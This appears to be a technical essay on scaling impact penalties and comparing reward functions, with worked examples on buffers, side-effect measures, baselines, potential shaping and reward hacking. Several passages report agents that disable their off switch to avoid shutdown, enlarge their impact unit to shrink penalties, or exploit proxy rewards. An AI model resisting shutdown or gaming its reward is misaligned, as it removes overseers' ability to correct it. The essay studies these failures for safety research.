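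The same issue can arise in medicine. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies* compares ways of preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements in the English health service. It calculates each option's net monetary benefit, which is the scaled rule's total multiplied by R, the threshold price of a year of healthy life (for example, £20,000). The analysis recommends the option with the highest net benefit. Scores that preserved only the top option would be enough for that recommendation, but a doctor whose patient cannot take the recommended drug needs to know which option comes second.

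The runners-up can change because squaring the pay alters the weights in the average behind "deals get worse over time". For plans a, b and c in rising order, with R(a, b) for the value at which b overtakes a, that average is

R(a, c) = w × R(a, b) + (1 − w) × R(b, c), where w = (u(b) − u(a))/(u(c) − u(a)).

With the original pay, w is 20/45, or about 0.44, and the newspaper route overtakes doing nothing at 4/45, or about 0.089. Squaring the pay lowers w to 400/2025, or about 0.20. This moves the average towards the second switching point, so the newspaper route now overtakes doing nothing at 215/2025, or about 0.106. Between 0.089 and 0.106, the two sets of scores give opposite rankings of these two plans.

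No other choice of I′ would avoid this. If doing nothing has zero impact, the newspaper route must have an impact of 215 to keep the two switches between winners, but an impact of 2025 × 4/45 = 180 to keep its switch with doing nothing at 4/45.

### What choices reveal about the scores

Suppose an observer knows R and sees the full ranking of the plans at every value of it, but not the scores themselves. The observer can find all three switching points and solve for the weight:

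w = (R(b, c) − R(a, c))/(R(b, c) − R(a, b)).

For the chores this gives (3/25 − 4/45)/(3/25 − 1/20) = 4/9, so mowing's pay lies four ninths of the way from nothing to the pay for newspapers. This is correct, since 20 is four ninths of 45. As in conjoint measurement, we can find a ratio of differences by knowing only which option is better in each comparison.

The method fails if the three plans lie on one line, because the switching points are then all equal and the formula becomes 0/0. The ranking reverses at that one value of R. In this case, we can keep the full ranking at every R by replacing u with any order-preserving u′ and setting the impacts to r times u′, plus a constant if needed to keep them nonnegative.

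A plot can show the difference between seeing only the winning plans and seeing full rankings. Each plan is a point, with its utility on one axis and its impact on the other, and the switching point of two plans is the slope of the line through them. *Symmetric polyhedral scenes and parallel redrawings* (2026) defines a parallel redrawing as a new placement of points that keeps the direction of every edge.

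Someone who sees only the winners knows the slopes between neighbouring winners. The edges between them form a chain from a₀ to aₙ, and we can change the length of each edge separately without changing its slope. In the replacement theorem, u′ sets the width of each edge, and the width and slope together determine the change in I′ along it.

Full rankings also give the slope from the first plan to the third, which forms a triangle with the two links of the chain. If all three sides keep their directions, only the triangle's position and size can change. *Exploring the infinitesimal rigidity of planar configurations of points and rods* (2021) describes these changes as two translations and one dilation. The translations add a constant to every utility or to every impact, and the dilation multiplies every utility and every impact by the same positive number. So for three undominated plans that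 don't lie on a line, full rankings determine utility and impact on interval scales with a shared unit.

Switching points can also locate a plan that never wins. For example, gardening overtakes doing nothing at R = 1/15, and the newspaper route overtakes gardening at R = 1/10. Once the observer has fixed the scores of doing nothing and the newspaper route, a line with slope 1/15 through the first and a line with slope 1/10 through the second cross at a single point, which gives gardening's pay of $15 and its time of one hour. A plan that loses to every other plan at every R has no switching points, so its position remains uncertain.

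Knowing the impacts makes the winners more informative. If we hold I fixed and require the same partition, then for neighbouring winners

u′ᵢ − u′ᵢ₋₁ = (Iᵢ − Iᵢ₋₁)/rᵢ = uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁.

Every difference in utility between appearing plans must therefore stay the same, so on those plans u′ can differ from u only by a constant. An observer who knew only the hours and the switching points could work out that mowing pays $20 more than doing nothing, since 1/(1/20) = 20, and that newspapers pay $25 more than mowing, since 3/(3/25) = 25.

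The utilities of plans that are never chosen can vary more. Babysitting takes three hours, so any pay below 20 + 2/(3/25), or about $36.67, keeps it out of the partition. If it must also stay above mowing in utility, its pay can be anything above $20 and below about $36.67.

Economists face this problem when they study consumers who maximise utility minus what they pay. Impact corresponds to the quantity bought, and 1/R to the price. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) proves that some utility function explains a finite set of observed choices in this way if and only if the choices satisfy cyclical monotonicity. This condition means that no reassignment of the chosen bundles among the observed prices would lower the consumer's total spending.

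Suppose someone mows when an hour costs $15 and delivers newspapers when an hour costs $5. The total cost is 15 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 35 dollars, and swapping the two jobs would raise it to $65, so the choices pass the test. The opposite choices, newspapers at $15 an hour and mowing at $5, would fail. Passing doesn't determine the utilities, because these two choices show only that newspapers are worth between $15 and $45 more than mowing. The observer needs the exact price at which the person switches jobs, $8.33 an hour, to determine that the difference is $25.

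### Infinite sets and several kinds of impact

The proof uses the smallest margin among the plans that never win. An infinite set of such plans may have no smallest margin, and the theorem can then fail. Let plan x have utility 0 and impact 0, and let plan y have utility 2 and impact 2, so the choice between them switches at R = 1. Add a plan c with utility 0 and impact 1.8, and an infinite sequence of plans b₂, b₃, b₄, …, where bₖ has utility 1 − 1/k and impact 1.5 − 1/k. None of the added plans ever wins.

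We now raise the utility of each bₖ to 2 − 1/k and leave the other utilities alone, which keeps the order. To keep the switch at R = 1, y's impact must exceed x's by exactly 2. For bₖ to lose to x at R = 1, its impact must exceed x's by more than 2 − 1/k. The impacts of the bₖ must therefore get arbitrarily close to y's as k grows. But c has more impact than every bₖ and less than y, so every bₖ must stay below y by at least the fixed difference between c and y. Therefore no order-preserving I′ meets these conditions.

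Some of the simplicity of the finite case extends to infinite sets of options. In *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove that for any set of options and two objectives, all the best options at a given exchange rate between the objectives have the same pair of scores, except at countably many rates.

Scoring two kinds of impact separately can break the theorem even with three plans. Suppose a robot maximises u − λI − μJ, where I measures breakage, J measures energy use, and λ and μ are positive penalties. (The numbers are again invented.)

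| Plan | Utility | Breakage (I) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long way | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The short way beats staying when λ is below 1, and the long way beats staying when μ is below 2. The long way beats the short way when μ is below 1 + λ.

Suppose we raise the utility of the long way from 2 to 3, which keeps the order of the utilities. If staying put has no impact of either kind, then to keep each way's boundary with staying, the short way must have the same impacts as before, and the long way must have 1.5 units of energy and no breakage. But the long way then beats the short way whenever 1.5μ is below 2 + λ. At λ = 0.5 and μ = 1.6, the robot used to take the short way, which scored 0.5 against 0.4 for the long way. It now takes the long way, which scores 0.6 against 0.5 for the short way.

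With one kind of impact, the winning plans form a chain, and each new winner adds only one boundary to preserve. With two kinds, three winners can all border one another, as they do here, and their points then form a triangle. Preserving all three boundaries fixes the triangle's shape, so u′ must be a positive affine transformation of u on these three plans.

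## What an ordering of impacts does and does not protect

By the replacement theorem, a designer can transform the impact function in any order-preserving way, provided someone adjusts the utilities to match, but usually nobody does. The designer has one utility function and an impact function that may be reliable only in how it orders plans. It scores catastrophic plans above acceptable ones, but nobody knows by how much.

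Suppose an agent has three plans, and two impact scales put them in the same order. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Utility | Wide impacts | Narrow impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable plan | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |

With the wide impacts, the scaled rule switches from doing nothing to the acceptable plan at R = 2 and to the catastrophe at R = 18. With the narrow impacts, the catastrophe overtakes doing nothing at R = 1.5, before the acceptable plan would at R = 2, and no value of R makes the agent carry out the acceptable plan. Lowering the catastrophe's utility to about 0.53 would restore the switches at 2 and 18, but the designer would need to know those switch points to calculate that utility.

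More generally, let the acceptable plan have utility s and the catastrophe utility 1, with doing nothing at zero on both scales. The acceptable plan wins over some interval only if the catastrophe's impact is more than 1/s times the plan's, which is more than twice for s = 0.5 and more than ten times for s = 0.1. An ordering guarantees only that the catastrophe's impact is greater than the plan's.

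The constrained rule does better. The agent carries out the acceptable plan when the limit is at least 1 and below 10 with the wide impacts, or at least 1 and below 1.5 with the narrow ones, so narrowing the impacts shrinks the safe range without eliminating it. If some acceptable plan has less impact than every catastrophe, the designer can set the limit at that plan's impact. The limit then rules out every catastrophe, and the agent achieves at least as much utility as the acceptable plan would.

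The designer can set this limit with one well-chosen reference plan instead of a number, because the rule "no more impact than this plan" allows the same plans after any order-preserving change to the impact scale.

Under the scaled rule, setting R from a reference plan protects against catastrophe but doesn't guarantee a useful agent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has zero impact, the agent never chooses a plan with impact above R. Setting R to the impact of a plan that ranks below every catastrophe in impact is therefore safe on any scale. But with the narrow impacts, the agent does nothing at every R below 1.5.

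### How wide the gap has to be

A designer who raises R in steps can miss the acceptable plans, so TurnTrout measures the room for error with a buffer. Some satisfactory plan is sure to have won by the time R reaches a first value, and no catastrophe can win while R is below a second value. The partition is α-buffered, for a positive α, if the second value is at least 1 + α times the first. With the wide impacts, the ratio is 18/2 = 9, so α is 8.

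Under the constrained rule, the narrow impacts give a ratio of 1.5, so α is only 0.5. A designer who doubles the limit from 0.4 to 0.8 and then to 1.6 skips over the safe range and allows the catastrophe.

TurnTrout's criterion for a buffer needs only a few estimates, not the whole partition. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let some plan have zero impact. Write ρ for the least impact of any catastrophe divided by the greatest impact of any reasonable plan, and a and b for the utilities of the worst and best reasonable plans. The partition is α-buffered if either of these holds:

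- Simple criterion: ρ(b − a) ≥ 1 + α.
- Refined criterion: (ρ − 1)(b − a)/(1 − a) ≥ 1 + α.

To see why, we can measure impact in units of the greatest impact of any reasonable plan. The best reasonable plan has at least b − a more utility than any plan scoring below a, and at most 1 more unit of impact, so it has overtaken all of those plans by R = 1/(b − a). A catastrophe has at most 1 more unit of utility than the zero-impact plan and at least ρ more units of impact, so it can't win before R = ρ. Dividing ρ by 1/(b − a) gives the simple criterion. The refined criterion compares the catastrophe with a reasonable plan instead. The gain in utility is then at most 1 − a and the extra impact is at least ρ − 1, so the catastrophe can't win before R = (ρ − 1)/(1 − a).

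TurnTrout's example has an impact ratio of 10 and a utility spread of 0.3. The simple criterion gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the refined criterion gives 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α = 3.5. The post prints 4.5 for α, which is really the value of 1 + α. (One of its exercises gets this right: with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, it asks for a ratio of 10 to reach α = 2.6, and 9 × 0.2/0.5 is indeed 3.6.)

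The estimate is also cautious, because the catastrophe has to beat the best reasonable plan too, which has a utility of 0.7 here. It can't do that until R reaches 9/0.3 = 30, which is nine times the value of R (10/3) by which a reasonable plan has won.

Both criteria need more than an ordering, because the impact ratio ρ is meaningful only on a ratio scale and the utilities need at least an interval scale. Taking square roots of the impacts preserves their order but changes a ratio of 10 to about 3.2, and the refined criterion then gives 1.08 instead of 4.5. TurnTrout accepts that any estimate of the ratio will be informal, but argues that it at least concerns the right quantity.

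### A unit for R

Another of TurnTrout's exercises describes a team that has proved its partition 1-buffered and plans to start at R = 1. Starting there could still be disastrous, because the buffer is relative. If we record the wide impacts in a unit 100 times as large, they become 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The switches move to 0.02 and 0.18. The second is still nine times the first, but at R = 1 the agent carries out the catastrophe.

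TurnTrout suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. If the first value is safe, a 1-buffered partition is just enough for these steps. The first step doubles R, and every later step raises it by a smaller factor, so no step can skip the acceptable interval.

The paperclip comes from Turner's earlier post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which proposes a device that makes one paperclip whenever it receives a signal. The agent predicts the impact of sending the signal and uses that as the unit by which it divides its other penalties. This gives it a reason to make paperclips more disruptive, since a larger unit would shrink every other penalty. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) reports that Turner's answer was a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than the greatest possible gain in utility, on any action that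 the agent expects to enlarge the unit.

The post also suggests finding the smallest non-zero impact among, say, 50 similar actions, and then using the smallest such value calculated so far as the unit. If the unit is too small, the agent will be too cautious, which is much better than letting it cause too much damage.

### Limits against penalties

TurnTrout defended the penalty against Donald Hobson's objection, but acknowledged that the buffer criterion is simpler for a limit on impact. The criterion only requires the first undominated catastrophe to have 1 + α times the impact of the first undominated reasonable plan, whatever the utilities are.

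Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a broader case for using limits when training neural networks to meet non-negotiable requirements. One of their examples minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1, so no penalty gives the right answer, as with the detour under v.

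Finding a suitable coefficient can also take many attempts. In one test, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a coefficient that removed close to half of a network's parameters. This kind of trial and error is tolerable when the goal is to set a network's size, but much less so when one of the trials might be a catastrophe.

They add that relaxing a limit is a visible decision, while lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning. They don't extend the argument to soft preferences, and they warn that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data and violate it on new data.

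Limits have their own weakness, because they don't penalize any impact up to the limit. If we add a plan with utility 0.51 and impact 9 to the wide impacts, an agent with a limit of 9 prefers it to the acceptable plan, causing nine times the impact for a gain of 0.01 in utility. Under the scaled rule, the agent wouldn't make that trade until R reached 800.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) chose a penalty over a limit because they considered limits too inflexible. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however great the reward, because it can't unbreak the eggs. This objection seems to me to apply more to a limit of zero than to limits in general.

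A graded limit could permit breaking a few eggs and still forbid burning down the kitchen, but the designer would have to choose the threshold.

A designer can also rank low impact strictly above reward, so that no gain in reward justifies any extra impact. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses such a ranking in a design for agents that accept human correction, placing low impact below deference and truthfulness but above the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum, so the sizes of impact differences matter, even though the ranking itself appears to need only their order. To preserve the ranking, the weight on impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where B is a bound on the size of the task's utility and c is the smallest difference in impact that has to count.

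With B = 1 and c = 0.01, the factor is 200. An order-preserving change that shrank the smallest difference to 0.0001 would raise the factor to 20,000, so the spacing of the impacts matters. Among the three plans in the table, giving strict priority to low impact would always mean doing nothing.

### How side-effect measures get their scale

Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the current state deviates from a baseline state. One simple measure is unreachability, which is high if the agent can't easily get back to the baseline. Unreachability doesn't rank irreversible side effects by severity, because they all get the maximum score of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In a small grid-based test, an agent had to push a box out of its way and could do so in two ways. Both were irreversible, but one left the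 box stuck in a corner. The penalty was the same for both, so the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box.

The alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than from the baseline, then averages these losses. This ranked the two pushes correctly, and the agent took the safer route.

The average can compress large differences, though. Suppose a room's state consists only of which of its 100 vases are broken, and nobody can repair them. Each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. If we ignore how long it takes to reach them, breaking k vases has an impact of 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase and almost 1 for all 100.

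Now suppose the acceptable plan breaks one vase and has utility 0.5, while the catastrophe breaks all 100 and has utility 1. The catastrophe's impact is just under twice the acceptable plan's, so the acceptable plan is never the best choice under the scaled rule. Measuring impact by the number of broken vases puts the plans in the same order, but makes the acceptable plan the best choice from R = 2 to R = 198.

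Krakovna and colleagues set β by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each environment and keeping the one that did best on a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. This is reasonable in a gridworld, where failures do no harm.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

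PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s).

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, not the impact allowance, and λ acts like one divided by the allowance. SCALE is either the penalty for some mild action or the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The auxiliary functions determine how far apart the impacts are. If each vase has its own function, equal to 1 while the vase is intact, the penalty before scaling is the number of vases broken. If each state has its own function, the method can reduce to relative reachability. Two designers using the same method with different auxiliary functions could rank every plan in the same order, yet one would judge breaking 100 vases to be 100 times as bad as breaking one, and the other less than twice as bad.

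Dividing by SCALE removes some of the arbitrariness. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive number changes the penalty and SCALE by the same factor, so the scaled penalty stays the same. Adding a constant to the rewards also leaves it unchanged if SCALE is itself a penalty, but not if SCALE is the sum of the auxiliary values. Suppose SCALE is that sum and there is one auxiliary function, worth 100 after doing nothing and 90 after some action. The scaled penalty is then 10/100, or 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, an extra reward of 1 at every step adds 250 to both values. The scaled penalty falls to 10/350, or about 0.029, although the auxiliary goal is effectively the same.

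Turner and colleagues used the sum, 30 random auxiliary functions and a default λ of 0.67. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent could then collect no auxiliary reward, so the penalty equalled SCALE and the total was 1 − λ. The agent therefore never finished the task this way when λ was above 1. When λ was very small, the agent caused side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner it could not be moved out of. The normalisation fixes the upper end of the useful range of λ in advance, but the lower end was found by experiment.

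A penalty can also have the right sign but the wrong size. Suppose the agent will be shut off two steps from now unless it disables its off switch, and an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing it with shutting down would give 250. Turner and colleagues corrected this by simulating several more steps of inaction before comparing the values.

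Later researchers have not settled how to choose the coefficient. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop SCALE and adjust the coefficient after each observed success or failure. This can limit how often failures recur but can't prevent a first catastrophe. Impact itself is also hard to measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that existing measures work mainly in simple environments such as gridworlds and depend on states that an agent in the open world can't fully observe.

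### Where zero lies

An impact measure also needs a baseline that counts as no impact. The starting state is a poor choice because, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, it encourages the agent to stop other people from changing anything. In a gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. An agent penalised by relative reachability, with the starting state as the baseline, took the sushi away because eating it would be irreversible.

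Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this but creates another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

No coefficient or limit can correct these mistakes, because in both cases the bad plan earns the same reward as the good one and has less measured impact. The usual remedy is the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The table shows which tests different agents failed in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

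| Agent | Failures |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Traps the crate, bumps into a person, disables the off switch |
| Starting-state baseline | Disables the off switch, interferes with a moving pallet |
| Never-acted baseline | Puts the rescued vase back |
| Stepwise baseline, penalising only losses of ability | Disables the off switch |
| Stepwise baseline, penalising gains and losses | None |

The stepwise baseline is still in use. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to penalise only negative effects.

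These baselines set the zero of impact rather than of value, and the best-performing agent in the table treats large improvements as impact too. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead use a baseline for value, which is the expected value, by the designer's preferences, of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below this baseline counts as harmful. A ranking of the agent's plans can't supply the baseline, because even the best plan might be worse than having no agent.

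One reference point doesn't separate a broken vase from a ruined city, since both are below the baseline. The second reference is orthogonal value, the expected value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and very simple to describe. In the computer game Minecraft, it might be a world of random blocks where players had spent years building a city. If V₀ is the baseline value and V₁ the orthogonal value, then performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, when

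V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 7 is about 0.1-catastrophic and a performance of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. These two references fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for temperature. Changing the unit or the zero of value therefore does not change η. Squaring the values 0, 3.9 and 7.8 keeps their order but raises η for the middle one from 0.5 to 0.75.

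The definition applies to a way of designing agents, averaged over the designer's uncertainty about the world and their own preferences. It doesn't classify individual plans, so a designer who wants to use TurnTrout's criterion still has to decide which plans are catastrophes.

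## 2022 to 2024: When two reward functions rank every policy the same

Each of TurnTrout's plans has a single utility, but reinforcement learning usually scores an agent one step at a time. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on that state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average return.

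A policy's value therefore corresponds to a plan's utility, but individual rewards do not. An order-preserving change to the rewards can reverse the ranking of policies, even when nothing is random. Suppose one path earns rewards of 3 and 3, and another earns 1 and 4.5. Without discounting, the first path is better, with a total of 6 against 5.5. Squaring each reward preserves their order but changes the totals to 18 and 21.25, so the second path becomes better.

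Adding a constant c to every reward preserves the ranking of policies if every path goes on forever, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. If the task can end, the ranking may change. A robot that earns −1 per step until it finishes does best by finishing quickly. If the designer adds 2 to each of those rewards, the robot earns 1 per step and does best by never finishing.

### Potential-based shaping

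Designers often add rewards along the way, since an agent rewarded only at the goal can take a very long time to learn. Suppose a robot has to go from room A through room B to room C, where it receives a reward of 10 and the task ends. With γ = 0.9, going straight there has a return of 9. If the designer adds a bonus of 4.5 for entering B, the direct route has a return of 13.5. But walking back and forth between A and B forever has a return of 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, so the best policy never reaches C.

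Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way round this in 1999, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain and extend. The designer chooses a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

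The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). This shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

In the example, let B have potential 5 and A and C have potential 0. C needs potential 0 because the task ends there. Entering B from A still adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but leaving B now subtracts 5. The direct route has a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, as it did without any bonus. A round trip from A to B and back has a return of 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

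Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added term is sure to preserve the optimal policies if the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues show that this holds even if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as jumping diagonally across a grid. They assume only that when a state has two possible successors, the agent might be able to choose between them.

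### The policy-ordering theorem

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can safely change more. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix an environment and a discount factor. They prove that two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Potential shaping.
- Redistribution over next states, which changes the rewards for the different results of an action but keeps their expected value.
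- Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

As an example of redistribution, suppose a robot crossing a wet floor succeeds 80% of the time and slips 20% of the time. One reward function gives 5 for success and 0 for slipping. Another gives 0 for success and 20 for slipping. The expected reward is 4 in both cases, so the two functions rank all policies the same, even though the second rewards only slipping. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens.

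Scaling is simpler, since doubling every reward doubles every policy's value. Adding a constant c to every reward isn't listed separately because it is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

Describing policies by their visit counts, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) do in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, helps explain why there are no other changes. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. A policy's value is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action.

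In an environment with one state, two actions, work (reward 3) and rest (reward 1), and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the visit counts add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Always working gives counts of 10 for work and 0 for rest, with a value of 30. Always resting gives counts of 0 and 10, with a value of 10. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step gives counts of 5 and 5, with a value of 20.

Each policy is now a point, and its value is a linear function of that point. The sum uses only expected rewards, so redistribution does not change a policy's value. Any mixture of two policies' points also corresponds to a policy, so the argument that expected utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation also applies to policies. If R₁ and R₂ rank all policies the same way, there is a positive number c for which R₂ − cR₁ gives every policy the same value.

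It remains to find the reward functions that give every policy the same value. Visit counts have to balance: the visits to a state x equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the expected arrivals. If P(x | s, a) is the probability of moving to x and P₀(x) the probability of starting there, then

Σₐ F(x, a) − γ Σₛ,ₐ F(s, a) P(x | s, a) = P₀(x).

There is one such equation for each state. If the agent can reach every state, the only other constraint on the visit counts is that they can't be negative. So any linear function that is constant on all the points must be a weighted sum of the equations' left-hand sides. If we weight the equation for each state x by −Φ(x) and add them up, the coefficient of F(s, a) is γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This is the expected shaping term, so R₂ is a scaled copy of R₁ plus potential shaping, apart from redistribution.

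The ranking of all policies therefore contains interval information. Squaring the values of working, tossing a coin and resting gives 900, 400 and 100, which keeps their order. But no reward function gives the policies these values, because the value of tossing a coin must be halfway between the other two, which is 500.

The replacement theorem therefore adds little when utility comes from a reward function and the agent can choose any policy. An order-preserving u′ that also comes from a reward function must equal cu plus a constant. Multiplying the impacts by c then restores the old partition.

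The theorem covers only one environment at a time. Suppose someone dries the floor, so that the robot slips 10% of the time instead of 20%. The expected reward for crossing becomes 4.5 under the function that rewards success and 2 under the one that rewards slipping. If another route has a certain reward of 3, the two functions now rank the routes differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that such disagreements can be arbitrarily large, because wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a redistribution of reward that preserved the ranking in the old environment can produce any expected rewards in the new one.

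### Agreeing only on the best policies

The same 2023 paper describes every change to the reward function that preserves the optimal policies of a given environment, even if it reorders the other policies. Such a change can assign any number Ψ(s) to each state s, which becomes the highest value attainable from s. Each action that was optimal in s must then have an expected reward equal to Ψ(s) minus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state. Every other action can have any expected reward below the amount this formula gives for that action.

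For example, suppose there is one state and three actions with rewards of 10, 9 and 0, and γ = 0.9. If we choose Ψ = 20, the first action must have a reward of 20 − 18 = 2, and the others can have any rewards below 2, such as −50 for the second and 1 for the third. Always taking the first action is still optimal, but an agent that learns only the second-best action would now take the third action instead of the second. Reinforcement learning often doesn't find the best policy, so preserving the whole order seems the better aim.

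The difference also matters in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that watching an optimal agent can never reveal its full ranking of the policies it doesn't use. A noisy agent reveals more. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in their long-run value and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. With β = 1 and d = 2, the odds are about 7.4 to 1. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 2 will infer that d = 1. The mistake halves every difference but doesn't change the order of the policies.

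An observer's mistakes about the transition probabilities or the discount factor are more serious, because the inferred reward function may then have the wrong optimal policies. Most methods also assume that people discount by a constant factor, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points to extensive behavioural research suggesting that they discount hyperbolically, more steeply over short delays than long ones.

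### A distance between reward functions

The policy-ordering theorem says whether two reward functions agree completely, but not how far apart they are if they don't. *STARC* (2023), short for standardised reward comparison, introduces distances that are zero exactly when the two orderings match. One of them works as follows:

1. Fix a policy with value V(s) from each state s. Replace each reward by the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than following the policy.
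2. Divide all the results by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares (unless they are all zero).
3. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.

Potential shaping and redistribution do not change the result of step 1, and step 2 removes differences of scale. The distance is therefore zero exactly when the reward functions differ only by the three changes in the theorem.

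Suppose the robot from the vase example repeatedly chooses between waiting, taking the detour and going direct, with the scores u (0, 6, 7) or v (0, 1, 10) as rewards. If the fixed policy chooses each action a third of the time, step 1 subtracts the average reward from each list. Step 2 then gives −0.81, 0.31 and 0.50 for u, and −0.47, −0.34 and 0.81 for v. The distance between them is 0.80, on a scale where 2 means exactly opposite rewards. The distance between u and 2u + 3 is zero.

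The functions u and v rank the three actions alike, but the distance between them isn't zero because they rank policies differently once random ones are included. Under u, always taking the detour earns 6 per step, and tossing a coin between waiting and going direct earns 3.5. Under v, the detour earns 1 and the coin toss earns 5.

The figure of 0.80 depends on the fixed policy and on how one measures size and distance. *STARC* compares many combinations of these choices, and only a distance of zero means the same thing under all of them.

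### When a proxy is safe to improve

A proxy is a reward function that stands in for the true objective. It could be safe without fully matching the true ordering, as long as improving a policy by the proxy never makes it worse by the true objective. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank two of those policies in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the functions are unhackable, even if one ties policies that the other separates.

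Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table gives the rewards for the three rooms in that order.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Reversed comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen |

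Leaving out only the kitchen is harmless, but leaving out both the kitchen and the bedroom is not. Treating all rooms as equally valuable is safe only if no room is worth more than two others combined.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives a score of 0.1 to a robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, and 0 to a robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day. Their true values are 0.1 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

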